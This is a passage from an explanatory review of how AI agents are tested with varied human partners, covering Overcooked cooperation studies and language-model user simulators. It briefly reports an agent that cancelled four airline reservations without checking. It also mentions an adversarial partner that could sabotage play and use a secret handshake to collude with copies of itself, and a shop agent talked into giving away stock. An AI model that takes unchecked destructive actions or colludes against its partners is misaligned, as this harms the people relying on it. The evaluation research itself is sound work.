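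Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner with another one halfway through a game. Without the sharing step, the agent kept playing as if it had the first type of partner and scored less in the second half. The full version also had the highest team score in a trial with 119 people. Swapping partners is an easy way to test variation within a person, though someone who is getting tired usually changes more gradually.

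When a tester samples partners at random, many are ones the agent already handles well. The tester could instead train an adversarial partner to make the agent fail, but the easiest way to do that in a cooperative game is sabotage. The adversary can even learn a secret handshake to recognize copies of itself, cooperate with them, and obstruct everyone else.

Chaudhary and colleagues restrict the search in two ways. The adversary can choose only the 16 numbers and cannot alter the generative model, so every partner resembles the cooperative ones in the recordings. It also looks for high *regret*:

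regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

Regret is a partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that stands in a corner scores zero with both, so its regret is zero. Another that passes onions across a counter might score 200 with a copy but only 60 with the agent, for a regret of 140. The search picks the second partner, which can cooperate but does so poorly with this agent. When Chaudhary and colleagues used an adversary that simply minimized the team's score, it produced mostly unproductive partners, including one that stood still in a corner.

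Regret works well for finding partners whose conventions don't match the agent's, but it is poor at finding unskilled partners. A beginner who scores 20 with another beginner and 50 with the agent has a regret of −30, so the search won't select them, even if the agent keeps getting in their way. Testers have to add such people separately, because a safety test needs them too.

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people online, each of whom played one game with each of six agents, in random order. In a kitchen where players could choose between onions and tomatoes, the adversarially trained agent scored 38% more than the previous best agent. In the other kitchen, its score did not differ significantly from those of two of the earlier agents, perhaps because all three were near the highest possible score. Chaudhary and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸¹, which about 40 games per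 agent could hardly produce. Their tests may have treated moments within a game as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the 38% gain.

### Blocked routes and unfamiliar kitchens

Kang and colleagues vary partners by making each avoid a particular situation, such as standing on a certain square while holding an onion. In its basic form, the method subtracts a fixed penalty from a partner's reward whenever it enters the blocked state, so the partner has to find another way to finish the job. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, so the program estimates how much each block lowers the score and gradually uses the most damaging ones less.

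The resulting partners take different routes and divide the work differently. In the task with four destinations, an agent trained with them scored 957 in cross-play, compared with 77 for self-play and 236 for Fictitious Co-Play. But a blocked partner still acts competently and just takes a detour, so the method covers habits of movement better than lapses of attention or preferences such as a dislike of onions.

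Kang and colleagues also ran a trial with 40 people, who played 60-second games of Overcooked without knowing which method had produced their partner. They balanced the order of the agents and drew each one from five training runs. Their agent had the highest average score in all five kitchens, collided with people least often per delivery, and got the best ratings for smooth teamwork. But they had tuned its settings for each kitchen, so it might do worse in a new one.

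Zhang and colleagues trained their agent and its partners in thousands of randomly generated kitchens, then tested the agent in the five standard kitchens, which they had kept out of training. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner. A simpler grid task showed why the agent needed variety in both layouts and partners. Two players had to meet at the same one of two goals, which is the same problem as in the corridor. An agent that had practiced with a copy of itself in many layouts coped with new goal positions, but when the partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners.

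Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 73 people aged 19 to 72 to one of two kitchens, where each person played 200 steps with each of six agents. Their own agent scored significantly higher than all five rivals, although it had not trained in either kitchen and four of the rivals had trained specifically for them. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

In each of these trials, the researchers' own new method performed best. Kang and colleagues did not compare their agent with Zhang and colleagues' agent or the adversarially trained one, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare theirs with either of the other two, so the newest methods can't be ranked on this evidence.

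### Keeping test partners apart

An agent can score well with its training partners just by learning their habits, so testers should use different partners. When dividing a pool of checkpoints between training and testing, they should keep all checkpoints from one training run together instead of splitting the pool at random, because the half-trained and fully trained versions of a partner probably share a convention. Similarly, they should divide human recordings by person instead of by game.

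Test partners vary in their distance from the training pool. New runs of the same method are the closest. Kang and colleagues also used partners from rival methods, which should differ more, and the scripted partner that favored tomatoes was further away still. Strouse and colleagues' untrained test partner was much closer to their training pool, because a third of their agent's training partners were also untrained networks. They concede that the agent's success with such a partner may not be surprising.

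Human proxies need the same care. Zhang and colleagues fitted one set of proxies to 70% of the recorded games and a separate set, used for testing, to the remaining 30%. For most kitchens, the test proxy was fitted to only five games. All the recordings come from the collection that Carroll and colleagues published in 2019. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study cooperation with strangers. If many of those researchers chose their methods by the score with proxies from this one collection, the field's methods may be tuned to a few dozen recorded games.

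### Proxies and people disagree

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested the same agents with human proxies and with people in *Who is Helping Whom?*. They recruited 36 students, including five for a pilot. In the Counter Circuit layout, either chef can make soup alone, while in Forced Coordination neither can. COLE also trains an agent with a population of partners.

| Training method | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
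|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| Maximum Entropy | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| Hidden-Utility | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

Every agent scored higher with the proxy than with people, usually at least twice as high. Part of that difference could come from the length of the games or how quickly people press keys, but the change in ranking is harder to explain that way. In Counter Circuit, the Hidden-Utility agent ranked first with the proxy and COLE tied for last, but with people COLE ranked first and the Hidden-Utility agent third. With so few participants, some of the differences between agents with adjacent ranks may be due to chance.

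Other trials show that tests with a proxy can overstate or understate an agent's advantage over its rivals. Chaudhary and colleagues' agent clearly beat its rivals in both kitchens with a proxy, but did so in only one with people. In Counter Circuit, the Hidden-Utility agent did no better than the Maximum Entropy one with a proxy (107 points to about 110) but scored significantly higher with the 2023 volunteers, probably because the proxy showed few of the habits that the method had prepared the agent for. Kang and colleagues' agent, by contrast, came first in all five kitchens with both proxies and people. Developers can use a proxy to help discard agents that fail badly, but they need to test with real people to choose between two good ones.

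### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar states

Gessler and colleagues argue that many failures in Overcooked happen because agents meet situations they never saw in training, and have little to do with understanding a partner. Their example is a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own pair of bulbs, and the animal determines whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered one lights up. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, he could work out the answer from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. But if Alice pressed the same button throughout training, Bob has seen only two of the bulbs, and he fails with a new Alice who presses a different button because he has never seen the bulbs it lights.

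Gessler and colleagues tested whether this happens in Overcooked. They trained ten agents by self-play, but started each game from a situation that had come up when the agents played with one another. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself. The table shows the average scores for the three kitchens in which ordinary self-play had done poorly.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: strangers | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: strangers |
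|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Scores with strangers more than doubled in two of the kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers came mostly from unfamiliar states. This explanation fits the results in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost vanished, better than those in Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remained. Carroll and colleagues considered it in 2019 but thought it unlikely, partly because their planning agents, which can handle any state, also did worse with a proxy.

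Why the agent freezes affects how to interpret older results, though it makes no difference to the person working with it. Half-trained partners leave plates in odd places, so training with checkpoints may help because the agent sees messier kitchens, not because it learns to judge its partner's skill. Even the tomato result could have this explanation, since agents trained with the older methods had learned only to cook onions and had little experience of a pot with tomatoes in it. A high score in Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that an agent can recognize what kind of person it is working with.

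Comparing an agent's actions in the same state with different partners gives better evidence that it adapts to them. Zhang and colleagues collected 8,000 games and picked out states that their agent had reached repeatedly with weak, middling and skilled partners. In one state, the agent holds an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion and the farther pot contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to use the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to fill it. With a weak partner, it more often completed the farther pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The visible state was the same, so the agent must have used what it had seen earlier in the game.

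OvercookedV2, a new benchmark from Gessler and colleagues, requires such inferences. In some of its kitchens, only one chef can see which recipe to cook, and wrong deliveries lose points. In one such kitchen, self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with new partners. Training from varied starting states raised the score with new partners only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play scored 46 with new partners, but only 64 with its own copy. Unfamiliar states explain much less here, because the agents had invented private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, that a new partner could not interpret.

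### High scores without cooperation

Both players in Overcooked get the same score, so a capable person can make up for a poor partner. If the person puts onions on the counter for the agent and the agent ignores them, the person can carry the onions to the pot instead. The team may score nearly as well, but the person does more of the work.

Biswas and colleagues count how often one player's action makes the other's possible, for example when one chef puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They call the exchange constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the players do not simply hand it back and forth. When agents played with people, the number of constructive exchanges correlated strongly with the score in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). In Counter Circuit, the four agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the exchanges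 that people started. The best scorer, COLE, averaged 76 points and fewer than two constructive exchanges per game.

A low count is not a fault in itself, because working separately is sometimes efficient. It is more worrying if an agent ignores most of its partner's attempts to cooperate, and the score does not reveal this. People notice such differences. In Strouse and colleagues' trial, teams with the proxy-trained agent delivered about as many dishes as teams with an agent trained in a group, but participants clearly preferred the proxy-trained agent.

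Scores are an even weaker guide to safety. An agent with a high average score can still fail completely with one person, and even a low score with that person would not show whether anyone was at risk. Testers therefore need to count harmful events directly for each partner. The closest measure in the Overcooked trials is Kang and colleagues' collisions per delivery, although these collisions happen on a grid and harm no one.

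The trials are also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of 40 people had a dangerous encounter in one game each, the upper 95% bound on the rate would be about 7%. Failures are more informative. If an agent keeps pushing against a person until the person gives way, the trial has revealed a fault that developers should fix before they put the agent in a robot.

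## Simulating varied users with language models

Testers usually have a language model play the customer from a written prompt, because a customer can say anything, while an Overcooked partner has only a few possible actions. A complete prompt has five parts, shown here for an invented customer of an online shop.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Return a kettle and get the money back |
| Private facts | The order number; the customer dropped the kettle |
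| Persona | Writes short messages without greetings; gets annoyed when the agent repeats a question |
| Rules for revealing information | Gives the order number only when the agent asks for it; mentions the fall only if the agent asks how the damage happened |
| Stopping rule | Leaves when the agent confirms the refund, or after two unhelpful replies |

The goal given to the model should state what the simulated user wants without supplying the words to ask for it. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban et al., 2025) found that a model without a goal is hard to steer toward a task, while one with a fully detailed goal just repeats it to the agent.

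The simulated user's private facts, and the rules for revealing them, determine whether the agent has to ask questions. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), the simulated user has a detailed requirements document that the coding agent cannot see, and uses it to answer the agent's questions. Without such rules, simulated users tend to give all their information at the start, as Zhou and colleagues observed, so an agent is not penalized for never asking questions.

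*Don't Guess, Just Ask* takes its personas from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. The personas are an expert who nitpicks, a person who makes vague requests, and one who keeps changing their mind. These types account for about 80% of SWE-chat. The test leaves out the rest, which is labeled only "other".

The rule for when a simulated customer stops can change an agent's score considerably. Suppose an agent solves 50% of problems quickly and another 30% only after a long exchange. Testing with simulated customers who never give up will show an 80% success rate. If half of real customers abandon the long exchanges, the true rate is 65%.

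### Why simulated users are so patient

Developers first train a language model to continue all kinds of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to give complete, well-organized and helpful answers. Naous and colleagues argue that this second stage makes the model worse at playing a person, who may type part of a thought and add the rest later.

One experiment tested whether models could stay in the user's role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. Someone who needed help would not have known it, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of cases. It also almost never ended a conversation where the real user had. Although GPT-4o is a stronger assistant than its smaller version, it was better at simulating users on only two of six measures.

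Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias inside a model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and subtracted the assistant average from the user average to get a direction that leads from assistant to user. When they pushed the activations in this direction, the model's messages became shorter and more casual.

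The push also made the model predict more often that users would leave. The model read 735 real conversations and judged after each reply whether the user would leave. The strongest push raised the share of conversations in which it predicted a departure from 48% to 67%, but at every strength it picked the right moment in less than 6% of them. GPT-5.4, a much stronger assistant, predicted a departure in only 26%.

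In a test with simulated mathematics students, the push corrected one fault and made others worse. The table shows how often each behavior appeared in students' messages.

| Behavior | Real students | Simulated students | With the strongest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

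The ordinary simulated students asked twice as many questions as real ones and rarely misunderstood, so a tutor that explains badly would have looked better than it was. Pushing the simulated students brought misunderstandings close to the real rate but produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes. It also made students with different profiles harder to tell apart.

Base models may be a better starting point for simulating users than models trained as assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites studies in which base models stayed closer to human behavior, while assistant models used less varied language and drifted from their personas in long conversations.

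### When a persona becomes a caricature

The easiest way to add behavior that simulated users lack is to write it into their personas. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses a language model to create less cooperative users under rules meant to keep them believable. Each user's traits must fit their life, so a distracted user needs a reason to be distracted, and users must not summarize the agent's points as an assistant would.

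Detailed profiles make simulated users more realistic. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes each user by more than 25 attributes, such as grammar, message length and style of feedback. When Jeong and colleagues gave their simulated students profiles of this kind, similarity to the real students rose from 2.57 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, whereas steering the model's activations had added only about 0.1. The profiles had an advantage, though, because each described the same student the judge compared the result with.

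A short emotional instruction can make a language model crudely exaggerate the emotion. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined the customers in τ-bench, some of whose instructions include a mood. When told that it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, whereas GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. Zhu and colleagues call this exaggeration *directive amplification*.

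They argue that it makes scores from different simulators impossible to compare, and the scores do differ widely. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on the shop tasks ranged from 49% with GPT-5 mini as the customer to 75% with GPT-5. But the range was just as wide, from 51% to 77%, when Zhu and colleagues removed the emotional instructions, so the choice of customer model affects scores even without them.

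Removing the instructions raised the average success rate on the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. Exaggeration cannot fully explain the rise, because the largest increase, almost 17 points, came with GPT-4o, which had barely exaggerated. Some of the instructions may have described difficult customers, so a tester who deletes them to prevent exaggeration may also make the simulated customers easier to serve.

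Personas can also fail in the opposite way, when the model gives everyone the same good habits. *GTA* (Lämmer, Colley and Ebel, 2026) simulated how 35,769 residents of Berlin plan their day and travel. Each resident's age, income, occupation and other attributes came from survey data that matched the census, and a small Llama model wrote each persona and chose the trips. Overall, the results were close to a real travel survey, with walking's share of trips within one percentage point and public transport's within two.

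The individuals were less convincing. Lämmer and colleagues describe "role model behavior", in which the simulated residents tended to cycle a lot, live healthily and stay home at night, whatever their profile. Many retired people cycled instead of walking or taking public transport. Trips under half a kilometer made up 2.9% of the total, compared with 12.0% in the survey. The profiles still had some effect, since richer residents drove more, as they do in reality. But as with traffic flow, a tester who checked only the totals would have missed how alike the people were.

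### Profiles from real conversations

Zhu and colleagues base their simulated users on the habits of real people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, rather than on invented personas. For each of 7,275 users, GPT-4o wrote a list of up to 15 commands for the simulator and illustrated them with quotations from that user's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, and one of its examples is "hmm i think the older people". The examples show how far the simulator should take each habit, which guards against caricature. The prompt keeps the task separate from this profile, so a tester can give any user any task.

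To check the profiles, Zhu and colleagues took 600 real conversations and had GPT-4o simulate each user pursuing the same goals, with and without the user's profile. They first removed any examples that came from the conversation being simulated. GPT-4o also judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. With the profile, the match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%.

The results behind that average differ greatly between knowledge and style. The simulated users matched the real ones in technical knowledge about 93% of the time, with or without a profile. Profiles raised the average match rate for the other four respects, which include personality, writing style and pace, from 7% to 33%.

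Later models do better on this test. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a score of 94.0 for a small model trained to play users and 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison.

On τ-bench, replacing plain customers with ones who had real profiles lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Across the six simulators, the change ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5. Each average is only slightly larger than its standard error across simulators, so the evidence that real profiles make the tasks harder is weak.

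The individual failures are more informative. In one airline task, the plain customer named two reservations to cancel and told the agent to leave the other passengers alone. A terse customer asked it to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent canceled four. Real people write like this, and the agent would have avoided the harm if it had checked before canceling. In another task, the customer was supposed to refuse a cancellation, but one with a hesitant profile agreed to it at once. That failure happened because the simulator didn't follow its instructions. Testers need to read such transcripts before they count the failures against the agent.

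The profiles also share the limits of their source data. WildChat's users are mostly young and well educated, and they were talking to a chatbot that could not take actions for them, such as cancelling a flight. Two-thirds of them contributed only one conversation, which is too little to distinguish lasting habits from a passing mood.

*Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) extracted user profiles from real conversations before Zhu and colleagues introduced their framework, which they call the first to use real behavioral data. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) goes further by generating new users. It converts conversations into numerical codes, learns how the codes are distributed, draws new codes from that distribution, and turns them into persona commands. Zhang and Sun's method draws new drivers in a similar way.

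### Training a model on users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM to write the user's side of a conversation, instead of instructing an assistant to act like a user. This reverses the roles in ordinary training, which teaches a model to write the assistant's side.

GPT-4o first summarized what the user wanted in each WildChat conversation, without the details. A conversation with three user messages then became four training examples. In the first, the model receives only the summary and writes the opening message. In the next two, it also receives the conversation so far and writes the user's next message. In the last, it receives the complete conversation and produces a special marker that ends it. This turned 343,951 conversations into just over a million examples. Naous and colleagues put all of a person's conversations into either the training set or the test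 set, so that the model could not score well by remembering individuals. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an assistant.

| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to a detector of AI text | 3% | 80% | 90% |

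UserLM was also much better at ending conversations where real users had. When the assistant could not answer a question and suggested another topic, UserLM stuck to its question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

Naous and colleagues then had two simulated users, GPT-4o and UserLM, bring programming and mathematics problems to the same assistant. The assistant solved 74.6% of the problems with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not have people bring the same problems to the assistant, so we can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer to the result with real users. UserLM passed on less of the necessary information than GPT-4o did, and it made up demands, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. Real users also do both, but perhaps less often than UserLM.

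A tester can give UserLM a goal but cannot directly control how patient it is, because Naous and colleagues trained it to imitate the general public. They suggest training more versions on particular groups, which would require many conversations from each group.

### Learning to describe a user

A simulator can reproduce only the habits mentioned in its description of the user, and it fills the gaps with generic behavior. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore improves the description and leaves the simulator unchanged.

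In one method, a language model reads a real conversation and describes the user's task and behavior separately. Another model plays the user from this description. A judge compares the simulated conversation with the real one and lists what the description missed, and the first model revises the description. After one round, similarity to the real user rose from 3.4 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale, and after ten rounds it reached 6.1. Since every round requires new simulated conversations, the researchers trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write the improved description directly. Its descriptions scored 4.95, compared with 3.90 for those by GPT-5.5, a much more capable model.

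Training made the descriptions more concrete. They might say that a user adds requirements one at a time, rather than that the user is "goal-oriented". *Back in Style* recommends similarly concrete descriptions for personas written by hand.

The researchers also tested the simulator on 147 people who had each contributed at least two conversations. For each person, they simulated one conversation using a description based on the other. The result matched the real conversation only modestly better than when they used a stranger's description, and even a stranger's description worked better than none. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making the simulator behave less like an assistant, and only a little from capturing the individual.

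Still, using the descriptions alone, GPT-5.4 mini could pick out a person's other conversation from four candidates 51% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. This is evidence that the descriptions capture lasting differences between people, and it means that a collection of behavior profiles can help someone link anonymous conversations to one person.

### Measuring coverage

A simulated population can consist of believable individuals and still contain the wrong mix. *Behavioral coverage* is how much of the range of real behavior the population reproduces, and how often. In their May 2026 comparison of 24 simulated users, Mehri and colleagues measure it in four steps:

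1. A language model describes the user's behavior in each real and simulated conversation: how they make requests, respond to the assistant, provide background and express themselves, and what each message does, such as informing or asking.
2. A second model converts each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that similar behavior gets similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts all the conversations into 500 groups by their embeddings.
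4. The researchers calculate what share of the real conversations and what share of the simulated ones falls into each group, and measure how far the two sets of shares differ.

The descriptions are essential because, when Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead, shared topics and vocabulary made every simulator look close to real users. To check the groups, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

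For the last step, the researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which can run in either direction. If *w* is a group's share of real conversations and *v* its share of simulated ones, then

forward divergence = Σ *w* ln(*w*/*v*)

backward divergence = Σ *v* ln(*v*/*w*)

Both are zero when the shares agree. In the earlier example with clear, terse and hostile users, the real shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, and the simulated ones 85%, 14% and 1%:

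forward = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.85) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.14) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.209 + 0.229 + 0.230 ≈ 0.25

backward = 0.85 ln(0.85/0.6) + 0.14 ln(0.14/0.3) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1) = 0.296 − 0.107 − 0.023 ≈ 0.17

The forward divergence reveals missing behavior because it weights each group by its real share. If hostile users fell from 1% to 0.1% of the simulation and clear users took their place, the forward divergence would rise from 0.25 to 0.47, while the backward divergence would rise only from 0.17 to 0.20. If the simulation had no hostile users, the forward divergence would be infinite. Mehri and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant to every group.

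The backward divergence rises when simulated users behave in ways that real users rarely do. If 5% of simulated users gave profuse thanks and only 0.1% of real users did, that group would add about 0.20 to the backward divergence and almost nothing to the forward one.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare Overcooked partners, reflects both faults because it measures how far each set of shares is from the midpoint between them and averages the two results. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical populations to about 0.69 for populations with nothing in common.

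### How close the simulators come

Mehri and colleagues compared each simulator with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat. As a benchmark, they also compared the real conversations with similar ones by other real users. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon scores for a few of the simulators and for two mixtures, in which a randomly chosen model plays the user in each conversation.

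| Simulated users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |

The best single simulator on coding scored 0.246, almost nine times the benchmark. The benchmark is mostly noise. With 5,000 conversations from each set of real users and 500 groups, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.025, so the two sets were almost indistinguishable.

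UserLM scored best of any single simulator on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data. On coding, its backward divergence (0.388) was higher than its forward divergence (0.328), so its main fault there was adding behavior that real users seldom show. Larger models did not always have better coverage; an 8-billion-parameter Llama model came closer to real users than a 70-billion-parameter one. These rankings hardly changed when Mehri and colleagues used other clustering algorithms or varied the number of clusters from 50 to 2,000.

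Mixing simulators helps when they err in different directions, but a mixture cannot produce behavior that all of its simulators lack. Suppose a second simulator in the three-user example produced 35% clear users, 46% terse ones and 19% hostile ones. It would be badly wrong alone, but an equal mixture with the original would have exactly the right shares. The errors of real simulators do not cancel this precisely. A mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.4 scored better than either alone, while adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a similar but better simulator made the score worse.

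Better descriptions also improve coverage. In their study of learned descriptions, Mehri and colleagues gave the simulator descriptions of either the task alone or both the task and the behavior, all written by UserRepGen-4B. Adding the behavior reduced the score from 0.354 to 0.273. These scores can't be compared with those in the table because the study used only 700 conversations. Spreading that few conversations over 500 groups can produce a score of about 0.2 by chance.

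### Reacting to a bad assistant

Coverage scores compare simulated users with people who talked to an existing assistant. A new agent may fail in ways that no recorded user encountered, just as a new driving system may brake where no recorded driver did. In *ConvApparel*, a Google study, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users react plausibly to an assistant much worse than the ones in the conversations they learned from.

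Researchers paid 897 people to shop for clothes with an AI assistant and collected 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, they assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant details and searched the catalog poorly. After each task, participants reread the conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was higher with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 versus 0.06), and average satisfaction was lower (0.23 versus 0.38).

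The researchers built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, including an instruction to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at every turn. For the third, they trained a model on the human conversations. In the most important test, the second shopper's examples and the third's training data came only from conversations with the good assistant, and all three shoppers then talked to the bad one.

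Meshi and Goldman (2026) write in Google's summary of the study that the prompted shopper remained "unnaturally polite and patient". The other two became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. They had apparently learned something about how shoppers react, rather than just copying the friendly tone of the conversations they were given. An agent tested only with the prompted shopper would have faced few consequences for its mistakes.

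None of the three could pass for human. A classifier trained to recognize simulated conversations gave theirs an average probability of 0.004 of being real, and a much simpler classifier based only on words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. This matters less than it seems to for testing an agent, because a simulated shopper with suspiciously perfect grammar can still lose patience when a real one would. Convincing typos also don't ensure realistic behavior, since a shopper who makes them can still be far too forgiving.

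The evidence about frustration is weaker than it looks, because a language model estimated it from the simulated conversations. On the human conversations, the same kind of estimate correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with the frustration shoppers reported. People reading the transcripts did no better. The study also included only one kind of bad assistant, and the worst outcome was an unsuitable pair of shoes. A shopper's annoyance at poor search results reveals little about how people would react to an agent that emptied their bank account.

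### Rare and harmful encounters

A simulator can have an excellent coverage score and still give a badly wrong safety estimate. In the three-user example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.047, which looks like a close match, but the simulator understates the agent's risk by almost two-thirds. The low score doesn't mean that this invented simulator is better than Gemini, because scores tend to be lower with three groups than with 500.

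Rarer groups hardly affect the score. If a group accounts for one real conversation in 1,000 and the simulator never produces it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises by about 0.0003, far less than the 0.028 between two sets of real users. A sample of 5,000 real conversations would include about five from this group, and because a cluster holds ten real conversations on average, the algorithm might well merge those five with more ordinary ones. Yet if the agent harmed half of the users in this group, it would cause 500 harms per million conversations, and the simulation would show none of them.

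The description of a rare kind of user may leave out what makes the encounter dangerous, even when the simulation includes that kind of user in the right proportion. "Rejects the answer and keeps arguing" fits both a customer who repeats the same complaint five times and the Anthropic employees who talked the shop agent into giving away its stock. A simulator could fill that group entirely with customers who repeat themselves and still get a perfect score for matching the proportions.

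Coverage also counts conversations rather than users, so a thousand despairing conversations get the same score whether they come from a thousand people on a bad day or ten people who return every night.

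## Comparing results from simulated users with results from real people

A simulated customer can sound much like a person and still lead the tester to the wrong success rate. Testers can check this directly by having people attempt the same tasks with the same agent. τ-bench makes this fairly easy, because a person can read the instruction normally given to a language model, and the program can score the conversation as usual. Two studies published in 2026 did this. Zhou and colleagues covered all 165 tasks, while *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, covered only 18 but recruited a wider range of people.

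### Success with people and with simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Three people attempted each task, which produced 495 conversations. Participants read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, typed a stop command when they thought they had finished, and rated the agent in a survey. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers in conversations with the same agent.

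The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. The standard error of the human figure is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, although picking the highest of 31 results exaggerates it somewhat. The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people and 22.2% with that simulator, so a tester who relied on the simulator would have underestimated the failure rate by about two fifths.

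Even the human figure may be too high. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one researcher accepted. Real customers can also be careless, and an agent is probably more likely to fail with a careless or confused participant.

### Four kinds of behavior

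Zhou and colleagues examined how the simulated customers differed from people by counting features of their messages along four dimensions: communication style, how much information they share, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The table gives examples.

| Dimension | What the program counts | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
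| Communication style | Messages with words such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Order numbers and other identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When it later asked which order, the participant typed "I am not sure". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences, then confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three messages, while the person needed eight, which gave the agent more chances to make a mistake.

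These counts are crude because the program looks for signs of a reaction in every message, whether or not the agent has just made an error. A customer who asks for a red suitcase "instead" of a blue one could count as having changed approach.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their results in the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. If a feature has the value *M* among simulated customers and *H* among people, its score is

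100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

A feature scores 100 when its values for simulated and real users are equal. GPT-4o's score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its score for the share of very short messages is about 7. Each dimension's score is the average of its features' scores.

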